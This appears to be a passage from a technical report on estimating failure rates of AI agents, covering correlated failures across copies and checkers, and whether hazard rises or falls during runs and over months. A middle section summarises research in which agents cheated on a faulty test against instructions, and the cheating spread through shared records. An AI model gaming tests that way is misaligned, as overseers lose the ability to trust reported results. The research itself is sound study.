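Converting a proof about tool calls into a rate per task also requires the distribution of task lengths. Suppose a proof limits the failure probability to 0.001 over a window of 50 calls, and the return condition holds. If 90% of tasks take 20 calls and 10% take 400, the average is 58 calls, or 1.16 windows. But a short task counts as one full window and a long task as eight, so the average is 1.7 windows per task. The valid bound is 0.0017 expected failures per task, nearly 50% higher than the bound calculated from the average length.

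## Independence between windows, runs and copies

The conversions so far produce expected numbers of failures, which can be added whether or not the failures are independent. If each of ten agents has 0.1 expected failures a year, the ten together have one expected failure a year, even if they always fail on the same day. But dependence does affect the probability of a year without failures, the spread of yearly losses, and how much information a series of tests gives about the failure rate.

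### Three claims under one name

Two events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. For an autonomous agent, a claim of independence can be about successive windows of one run, separate runs, or copies that operate at the same time.

Successive windows are independent if the outcome of one does not change the failure probability in the next. The chaining argument does not require independence, but an analyst who knows only the average failure rate needs it to calculate the probability of a failure-free year. Suppose an agent fails once a year on average and operators restart it each time. If the failures are independent, the probability of a failure-free year is e⁻¹, or 37%. If they come in bursts of ten, with one burst a decade on average, the probability is 90%. An analyst who assumes independence if failures cluster will therefore underestimate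 both the probability of a failure-free year and the number of failures in a bad one.

Each run begins from a fresh start, but runs can still be related because they share the same software, tools and test environment. Inference from tests depends on the runs being independent. For example, 1,000 clean runs support the earlier limit of 0.3% only if each run was a separate chance to fail. If an error in the grading program hides every failure, the later clean runs add no evidence to the first.

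Independence between copies matters to an insurer who covers many of them, and to a developer who has one agent check another's work. Copies can be dependent even when windows and runs are independent. For example, if an outage hits every copy on randomly chosen days, each copy's outcomes are independent from day to day, but the copies always fail together.

### A fleet of 10,000 agents

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1% probability of failing in a given year. If the copies fail independently, about 100 fail each year, give or take 10. If instead the only cause of failure is a shared fault that strikes every copy once a century, the average is still 100 failures a year, but all 10,000 failures in a century occur in the same year.

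Most fleets would lie somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two copies, which is 0 for independent copies and 1 for copies that always fail together, the variance of the yearly total is

np(1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of copies and p is each copy's failure probability. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Because the formula multiplies ρ by the size of the fleet, even a tiny correlation matters:

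| Correlation between two copies | Average failures a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

A shared fault can also distort the estimated average. Suppose the true average is 100 failures a year, half from individual faults and half from a shared fault that strikes once in 200 years. Ten years of records have only a 5% chance of including the shared fault, so an insurer using them would probably see about 50 failures each year and set the rate at half its true value.

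### Separately written programs

Engineers have tried to create independence. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate the effect of independence. If three versions fail independently, each on one execution in a million, at least two fail together on about 3 in a trillion. At one execution per second, the system would fail about once in 90 million hours. Without independence, its probability of failure in any one hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

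The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs.

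More than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs, and chance cannot explain a tenfold difference. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, when independence predicts about two, so the dependence did not come from a shared classroom.

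About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Programs with different mistakes could also fail on the same difficult inputs.

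Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several former students objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment used casual classroom methods and too little testing. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson point out that their programs had an average failure rate of only 0.0007 per input. They also note that the critics' own experiments had not tested whether failures were independent, so the critics' claim that stricter methods would remove the dependence was untested. A later NASA-led experiment tested for independence using 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and also rejected it. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the one problem they studied, and their programs were at most about 1,000 lines long.

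Majority voting among three programs still helped, failing on about 0.00004 of inputs on average, roughly 18 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

Testing can refute independence but can't confirm it for very reliable systems. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence predicts joint failures at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a test lasting 100 years would probably still show no joint failure. An analyst who then assumed independence would underestimate the rate about a thousandfold.

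Independence is harder to justify for copies of one agent than for separately written programs, because the copies share every fault. Only differences in their inputs, histories or random choices can keep them from failing together.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with this. But different language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer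 more often, even when they came from different companies.

This statistic takes it as given that both models are wrong. A developer who uses one agent to check another also needs the probability that both fail on the same task. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express it in terms of the two error rates and their correlation:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

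If two agents have error rates of 10% and 5%, the probability that both fail on the same task is 0.5% if their errors are independent, and it can be as high as 5% if they are not. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 2.5%. When failures are rare, the joint failure rate depends far more on the correlation than on the product of the two error rates. If each agent fails on one task in 1,000, a correlation of 0.3 makes a joint failure about 300 times as likely as under independence.

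Choosing a checker from a different model family may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues trained classifiers to judge claims from models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims accepted by both rose slightly.

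Adding more models has limits too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found an average error correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which gives 2.2 for k = 9. However many models one adds, the result cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independence predicts less than one.

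Even a correct table of pairwise correlations doesn't determine how often every model fails at once. Suppose each of three agents fails on half its tasks and any two fail together on a quarter. Those figures are consistent with all three failing together on a quarter of tasks or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in the study failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The observed figure rests on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Chen attributes the gap to a common cause that pairwise statistics cannot represent.

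### Failures that spread between agents

Agents that read one another's work can also pass failures on. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. Passing the test required a cheat that the instructions prohibited. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated once the record included a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

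The experiments also revealed a common cause of cheating that required no contact between agents. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions omitted it. A sentence in every copy's instructions can therefore raise the failure rate of a whole fleet.

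Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Other experiments, in which Vaid changed only the contents of the record, show that exposure itself has an effect, though neighbours might also behave alike for other reasons.

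The spread depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. On a second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results do not give a rate for deployed agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes real incidents in which misbehavior appeared to spread, but notes that the agents involved may already have been inclined to misbehave.

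Contagion between copies changes the average number of failures as well as the spread. Expected failures can be summed across copies that aren't independent, but only if each copy's failure probability is correct for the conditions in which it operates. Testing agents in isolation may give the wrong probability. Suppose 100 copies in a fleet fail by themselves each year on average, and each failure triggers an average of half a further failure. The fleet then averages about 200 failures a year, with a standard deviation of 28. With an average of 200 independent failures a year, the standard deviation would be 14.

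### Tests that may be correlated

The formula for effective votes also applies to test runs. If each pair of 10,000 test runs has a correlation of 0.01, the runs estimate the failure rate only as precisely as 99 independent ones. But an assessor rarely knows the correlation, and a series of runs without failures gives almost no information about it.

Salako and Zhao address this problem in two papers from 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. They use a model with two unknowns. One is x, the probability that a run fails. The other, written here as y, is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If y equals x, the runs are independent. If y is larger, failures cluster together and so do successes. The probability that n runs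 in a row succeed is

(1 − x) · (1 − x(1 − y)/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If each run fails with probability x and the runs are independent, the probability that all n runs pass is (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows. If every run has the same outcome as the first, that probability is 1 − x for any number of runs. Software with a 10% chance of failing each run would then have a 90% chance of passing a million tests.

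An assessor starts with a few beliefs about x and y, and many probability distributions may fit them. Salako and Zhao prove which of these leaves the least confidence, after n clean runs, that x is below a required bound b. In the later paper, the assessor has confidence θ that x is at most some ambitious goal g, and gives probability d to positively correlated runs. If we leave out negative correlation, the lowest possible confidence is

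A / (A + (1 − θ − d)(1 − b)ⁿ + d(1 − b)), where A = θ(1 − g)ⁿ

This holds when d is at most 1 − θ. The term A represents good software that passes every test. The next term represents software that is just worse than the bound but passes independent tests by luck. The last term represents equally bad software whose runs all have the same outcome, and this term does not shrink as testing continues.

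The table applies this formula with a bound of 10⁻⁴ and a prior confidence of 75%. For the middle two columns, this is the confidence that the software meets a goal of 10⁻⁵, and for the last column, that it has no faults.

| Clean tests | No doubt about independence | 1% probability of positive correlation | Same 1%, possibly fault-free software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
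| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 34% | 98.7% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% | 98.7% |

A small doubt about whether test runs are independent hardly matters for the first 10,000 tests, but it dominates later. After a million tests without a failure, confidence in the software almost disappears, because software that fails once in 100,000 runs would be very unlikely to pass them all with independent runs, while bad software with perfectly correlated runs would almost certainly pass. Runs could be correlated because the tests are all too easy or because the grading program misses failures. If the software might be fault-free, confidence does not collapse, because fault-free software would also pass every test. But confidence still levels off at 98.7% and never reaches 99%, however many tests the software passes.

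These are worst cases that the evidence does not rule out. They do not predict how often the software will fail. In one example from Salako and Zhao, 100,000 tests without a failure support a 99% confidence bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the tests are independent. A 0.35% prior probability of positive correlation raises the bound to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. Doubts about negative correlation, in which failures and successes tend to alternate, make almost no difference to the bound when no test fails, because a long run of successes is evidence against alternation.

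A few failures can eventually give an assessor more confidence than none. A mix of failures and successes rules out y = 1, under which every run would have the same outcome. Later successes are then evidence that x is small, and confidence can approach certainty. Salako and Zhao illustrate this with self-driving cars and a bound of one fatal event per 100 million miles. Each failure greatly increases the mileage required, and consecutive failures increase it further. But if the assessor initially considers positive correlation at least as likely as meeting the goal, isolated failures leave the worst-case confidence at zero however far the cars drive.

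The model relates each run only to the one before it, and its probabilities never change. It therefore can't represent a software update or a fault that appears only at certain times of year.

### Models of shared failure

To forecast losses, an analyst needs a model of how failures depend on one another. The simplest is the beta-factor model, which engineers use for redundant equipment. It assigns a fraction β of each unit's failures to causes that disable every unit at once, and treats the rest as independent. Suppose two agents each fail on one payment in 1,000, and a wrong payment goes through only if both fail. If the failures are independent, one payment in a million goes wrong. If β is 5%, about 51 in a million do, nearly all because of common causes.

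Counts of failures often vary more from year to year than independent failures would, which statisticians call overdispersion. A common model lets the failure rate itself vary at random. If the rate has mean m failures a year and standard deviation vm, the yearly count has variance m + v²m². With m = 100 and v = 0.3, the count's standard deviation is about 32, compared with 10 if the rate were fixed.

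In a shared frailty model, this variation comes from an unobserved factor that multiplies the hazard of every copy in a group, such as the copies running the same model version. Copies in a group fail independently given this factor, but because it is unobserved, each failure is evidence that the whole group is fragile.

The choice of model can matter as much as the amount of correlation. In the fleet of 10,000, a beta factor of 1% and a shared frailty that follows an exponential distribution both give a correlation of about 0.01 between copies:

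| Model | Average failures a year | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 200 failures | Chance that all copies fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 10 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Beta factor | 100 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Shared frailty | 100 | 100 | 14% | Practically zero |

An insurer using the frailty model would plan for about one bad year in seven, while one using the beta-factor model would plan for a rare total loss and might limit how many copies of one agent it covers. A few years of records would reveal the frequent bad years that the frailty model predicts, but could not rule out a common cause that strikes once in 10,000 years.

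## Whether the hazard changes as a run goes on

The constant-hazard formula applies the average hazard from one window to all later windows, which is valid only if the hazard does not depend on how long the run has lasted. For a language-model agent, the hazard could rise or fall during a run. The agent's context fills with old material, including its own mistakes, which may make further mistakes more likely. But an agent that has completed the early part of a job may have understood it and so be less likely to fail. Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions about whether the hazard rises or falls, mostly from the same data.

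### What a time horizon counts

The data come from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave 170 tasks, mainly in software, to skilled professionals and to AI agents. The length of a task is the time people need to complete it, which ranged from one second to 30 hours. Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve for each agent:

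success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, β determines how steeply success falls with length, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

A failure in these data is a task that the agent did not complete to the required standard, which need not be a harmful incident. The unit of time is human working time, and an agent may do an hour of human work in minutes. METR's data also give only the final result of each run, not when it went wrong. An insurer therefore cannot use these data to calculate the rate of harmful incidents per hour of operation. At most, they could show whether the hazard tends to rise or fall during a task.

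### From a constant hazard to a declining one

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard per minute of human working time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. The hazard would be constant if a task were a long series of subtasks and failing any one meant failing the whole task.

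If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should also be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The ratios for later models are further from 0.32. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives horizons of 66 minutes and 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, a ratio of 0.19, and 70 minutes and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a ratio of 0.10. These figures are uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

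In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s sets how long runs last, and the shape k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls with time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found values of k from 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. If k is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is closer to the figures for the newer models.

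Ord accepted this result in February 2026 because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1 (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). A better fit alone would not have been enough, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the same curve without it.

### Extrapolating from one hour to a thousand

Suppose 1% of an agent's runs fail in the first hour. The table shows what different Weibull shapes then imply for runs that continue without a restart.

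| Shape k | Hazard | Runs that survive 1,000 hours | Time until half have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | Falls quickly | 88% | 10.6 years |
| 0.6 | Falls | 53% | 1,160 hours |
| 0.9 | Falls slowly | 0.6% | 110 hours |
| 1 | Constant | 0.004% | 69 hours |
| 1.5 | Rises | Practically zero | 17 hours |

Every row would have the same perfect one-hour verification result. Even the ends of Hamilton's range for leading models, 0.6 and 0.9, give survival probabilities that differ by a factor of about 80.

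The shape matters just as much when an analyst extrapolates from long tasks to short ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% success rate on tasks of about 10 minutes. With a shape of 0.6, the agent reaches 99% only on tasks of about 37 seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's own curve does, although the two fit the data about equally well. Kwa and colleagues did not have enough data to measure horizons confidently even at 95% success. An insurer usually cares about failure probabilities well below 5%, where the estimate depends largely on the choice of curve.

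### Easy and hard tasks

Success rates can suggest that the hazard declines during a run even if it is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a hazard of 0.1% per minute, and the other half are hard, with a hazard of 1% per minute. The agent would complete 75% of one-hour tasks and 28% of ten-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, 75% at one hour would imply only 5% at ten hours. The success rate falls more slowly than that because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones. A Weibull curve through the two points has a shape parameter of 0.64, close to Hamilton's estimates. Differences in hazard between copies of an agent have the same effect, as described earlier, and Ord warned in a footnote to the 2025 paper that differences between tasks could too.

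Zhao proves that this problem affects every curve of METR's form with β of at most 1, because a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce any such curve exactly. β is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for the newer models above.

Zhao's more general result uses a frailty model in which the unobserved factor is the task's difficulty, Z. The agent completes a task of length t with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). If Z can have any distribution, a success curve with slope β is compatible with every shape k ≥ β within tasks, so the curve gives only a lower limit on k. Similarly, if a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 fits the success rates, the hazard within each task could have a shape of 0.6, 1 or 2. Testing more tasks would make the estimate of the curve more precise but would not narrow this range.

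### What repeated runs add

METR ran most tasks several times, and all runs of a task share its difficulty. In the frailty model, two runs of the same task both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). Doubling the term in brackets has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaged over tasks, this gives

P(two runs both succeed at length t) = P(one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) · t)

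An analyst can measure both sides of this equation and solve for k. In the example with easy and hard tasks, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 59% of the time, and single runs of two-hour tasks succeed equally often. The lengths differ by a factor of 2, so k is 1, the correct value for this example. If all tasks were equally difficult and the hazard fell with a shape of 0.64, two runs of a one-hour task would both succeed 56% of the time. Single runs would succeed that often on tasks about three hours long, which is a factor of 2.9.

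This method works only if the runs are independent after accounting for task difficulty. If a shared outage or an error in the grading program makes runs agree, the estimate of k is too high. The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length.

### The prefix assumption

To interpret k as a change during a run, we also have to assume that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task of that length. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR's data cannot confirm it, because METR did not run the same task at two lengths.

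Suppose an agent completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 70% of two-hour tasks. If the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task, the agent fails 10% of the time in the first hour and 22% of the time in the second, so the hazard rises. But the agent might fail 16% of the time in each hour of a two-hour task, because longer tasks are harder from the start. The completion rates would be the same, but the hazard would be constant. Zhao proves that whenever completion rates fall with length, some set of hazards that satisfies the prefix assumption will reproduce them, even if the assumption is false.

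Zhao tested the assumption on an arithmetic task. The model receives a starting value and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplies the current value by a number from the first list and adds a number from the second. The first 24 steps of a 48-step task are identical to a 24-step task. In the pilot, the open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such tasks eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task had 48 steps. Performance was also worse at the longer length in three further experiments on new sets of 100 tasks. With gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

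To find the cause, Zhao also gave the models the long lists but asked for only the first half of the values. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists accounted for most of the effect, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for about half, and asking for more steps also lowered accuracy.

The hazard at a given step therefore depends on the length of the whole job. Of the Qwen3-8B runs in one experiment that were still correct after step 18, 1.8% failed by step 24 when the task ended there, and 13.4% did when it continued to step 48. For such a model, an analyst needs to specify the job's length to give a single hazard for a given step.

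Without using the prefix assumption, Zhao could also test whether the hazard rises within a run. If a task's average hazard per step does not increase, the probability of getting all 48 steps right must be at least the square of the probability of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, the 48-step probability was on average 49.5 percentage points below that bound, so the hazard was higher in the second half of at least some tasks. This is direct evidence of a rising hazard, but it comes from an arithmetic exercise in which the models used no tools and took no actions.

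### METR's data reanalysed

Zhao also applied the method of repeated runs to two releases of METR's data, with 41,629 runs on 170 tasks and 24,008 runs on 228 tasks. The results depend on these assumptions:

- Runs of the same task are independent given its difficulty.
- The mix of difficulties does not change with task length.
- Success rates follow METR's form of curve.
- METR's choices about which runs to repeat or exclude did not depend on their outcomes.
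- The prefix assumption holds, if k is to describe what happens during a run.

The reanalysis found no evidence of a declining hazard, because none of the 95% intervals for k that Zhao counts as formal evidence lay entirely below 1. For leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes), the results often suggested a rising hazard. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, to avoid faults shared by runs that METR started together, the interval for k was entirely above 1 for all five leading models in the older release and for three of the five with enough data in the newer release.

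The results for the newer release depend heavily on how METR determined the length of each task. The median estimate of k across all eligible models was about 1.5, but it was about 1.3 for tasks that people were timed completing and about 1.0 for tasks whose length METR had estimated. When Zhao used only the timed tasks, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely above 1.

If longer tasks are harder from the start, as in the arithmetic experiments, the method overestimates k. An estimate above 1 may then mean only that difficulty grows faster than human working time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute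 tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Some evidence suggests that the prefix assumption also fails for agents on more realistic tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. The paper attributes this to correlated errors between steps, but the longer tasks may have been harder from the first subtask, so the comparison is not a clean test of the assumption.

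Hamilton's fits therefore do not show that the hazard declines during a task, nor does Zhao's reanalysis show that it rises. An analyst with only METR's data should treat the shape of the hazard as unknown, which leaves nearly the whole range of values in the 1,000-hour table possible.

### Errors recorded step by step

Other experiments score every step, so they can show when errors occur. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total of numbers they looked up in a list. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation continued. To find out why, they replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect, even when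 all their earlier answers were wrong.

Self-conditioning cannot explain a rising hazard before the first error, because the history contains no errors yet. It matters for agents that keep working after a mistake, since their first failure makes others more likely. It could also raise the hazard of a serious failure after a series of uncounted minor mistakes. Zhao's models reasoned before answering and their hazard still rose, so a model without self-conditioning may not have a constant hazard.

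Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 10,664 runs of older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, but these averages include steps after the first error, so part of the fall may come from runs that had already gone wrong.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) recorded the time of first failure directly. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait for a larger reward or take a small one, which ended the run and counted as failure. About 6% of the 84,540 runs failed at the start, and on average fewer than 1% of the remaining runs failed at each later step. The hazard across all runs fell sharply, but the decline could again come from mixing groups with different hazards, because the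 runs cover eight families of models and 64 combinations of conditions. The paper's hazard model allows for such differences by estimating the effects of the language model and the conditions separately from the effect of time.

### Measuring the shape for one agent

To measure how the hazard changes for a particular agent, a developer could run the same jobs many times and record when each run first fails. The developer would first have to define failure, because a mistake can happen long before its consequences appear. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the causes of 95 failed runs. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the gap before the failure became visible was typically 67% of the run's length. The hazard for faults could therefore fall during a run while the hazard for visible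 failure rises.

Repeating each job separates the effect of a run's age from differences between jobs. The developer should also run some jobs at two lengths with identical beginnings, and check at a fixed point whether each run is still correct. Zhao provides an exact test for this design. If the result will be used to calculate a yearly rate, the developer should measure time in hours of operation rather than human working time.

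Such a test is feasible for an agent with a 1% failure probability in the first hour. Out of 100 runs of 100 hours each, about 63 would fail if the hazard were constant and about 15 if the shape were 0.6. But if harmful incidents occur about once in a million hours, the same 10,000 hours of testing would most likely produce none. Measuring the shape for ordinary task failures does not solve this problem, because harmful incidents may have different causes and therefore a different shape.

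### Restarting the agent

If a restart makes the agent as good as new, operators can limit how long each run lasts. Whether frequent restarts help depends on the shape of the hazard. Suppose again that 1% of runs fail in the first hour. An agent that restarts every hour has about ten expected failures in 1,000 hours, whatever the shape. If the hazard falls with a shape of 0.6, leaving the agent running would be much safer, because the chance of any failure in that time would be only 47%. If the hazard rises with a shape of 1.5, an agent that restarts only after failures would fail about 51 times, so hourly restarts would prevent about four in five failures.

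In one of Zhao's experiments, Qwen3-8B's error rate returned to the level of a short task when the model received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct value from step 24. Outside such an experiment, someone would have to verify the intermediate value first, because the new run could otherwise begin with an error from the old one.

Shortening the context without a full restart has had mixed results. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier history reduced self-conditioning. In Mittal's experiments, however, a shorter history made success fall more steeply with the number of steps. Mittal suggests that the models lost intermediate reasoning they still needed.

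A restart also cannot remove a fault that lies outside the agent's context. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated. A restart also leaves damage to the environment in place. In one run, an agent meant to ask a colleague a question instead renamed its own account to that colleague's name, and clearing its memory would not have changed the name back. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves the agent's context and its controlled environment together, so that both can return to the same earlier point. This does not reverse effects outside that environment, such as a payment already sent.

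Results from retrying failed tasks can also be misleading about the effect of restarts. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models an agent that keeps its failed attempt in context, which makes it more likely to fail again. The evidence is a software company's report that its agent solved 76.1% of problems at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Independent attempts with the same success rate would have solved 98.6%. But some problems may be too hard for the agent, in which case clearing the context would not help. Yang's comparison with another agent, which started afresh each time, supports this explanation. That agent solved 33% of problems at the first attempt and 50% within five, whereas independent attempts would have solved 87%.

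## Whether the hazard changes from month to month

Over weeks and months, an agent's hardware wears, its software is updated and its mix of work shifts, so a failure rate that was accurate for the past year may be wrong for the next. Restarting the agent can clear its context, but it does not reverse these changes.

### A yearly total can hide a trend

Let λ(t) be the failure rate at calendar time t. The expected number of failures from time 0 to time T is the area under that rate:

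expected failures = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt

The standard model for a changing failure rate is the non-homogeneous Poisson process. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of how the US Department of Defense tests new equipment, the numbers of failures in separate periods are independent under this model, and each has a Poisson distribution. The mean for each period is the integral of the failure rate over that period.

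Suppose three agents each had six expected failures last year:

| Failures per year, as a rate | Expected last year | Expected next year |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Rose evenly from 2 to 10 and keeps rising | 6 | 14 |
| Fell evenly from 10 to 2, then levels off | 6 | 2 |

Under this model, last year's total has the same distribution for all three agents, so we cannot use it to tell them apart. The dates of the failures help a little. The agent with the rising rate would typically have two failures in the first half of the year and four in the second. But if an agent with a steady rate fails six times, four or more of the failures fall in the second half about a third of the time.

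### Wear, drift and growing use

NIST describes the failure rate of most products as a bathtub curve. The rate is high at first, falls over several weeks or months, stays roughly constant for most of the product's life and rises again as materials wear out. One of NIST's examples is a fuel pump that runs 800 hours a year and has a rising Weibull hazard. About 3% of the pumps fail in the first year and 30% within five years. Applying the first year's rate to all five years would predict that only 15% would fail.

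Software does not wear out, but hardware does, and a proof about a controller assumes certain motor strengths and sensor errors. The bound no longer applies once wear takes the hardware outside those assumptions. An analyst can verify the controller for a range of hardware conditions and rely on maintenance to keep the hardware within that range. The bound must then cover the worst condition in the range, so it will usually be higher than a bound for a single condition.

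Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, give an example of wear that affects a learned model. They trained the model on data from a ship's gas turbine with a healthy compressor. Its predictions became less accurate as the compressor decayed, although the model had not changed.

The operational profile can drift too. If the new situations lie inside the verified start set, a worst-case bound on each window still holds, but any estimate averaged over the old profile may be wrong. The bound does not cover situations outside the set. Timans and colleagues also tested an image classifier, trained on 11 years of satellite images, on images from the next five years as land use changed. Its error rate fell slightly in the second of those years and then rose sharply, so the early improvement did not predict the later results.

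Users can change both the exposure and the profile by delegating more as they come to trust an agent. Suppose the earlier agent, which fails on 0.1% of routine tasks and 2% of payments, is given 1,000 tasks in January, 5% of them payments, and 3,000 in December, 20% of them payments. Expected failures rise from about 2 a month to about 14, although the agent is no less reliable on either kind of task. If users also stop checking its work, mistakes they once caught will become incidents.

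### Updates

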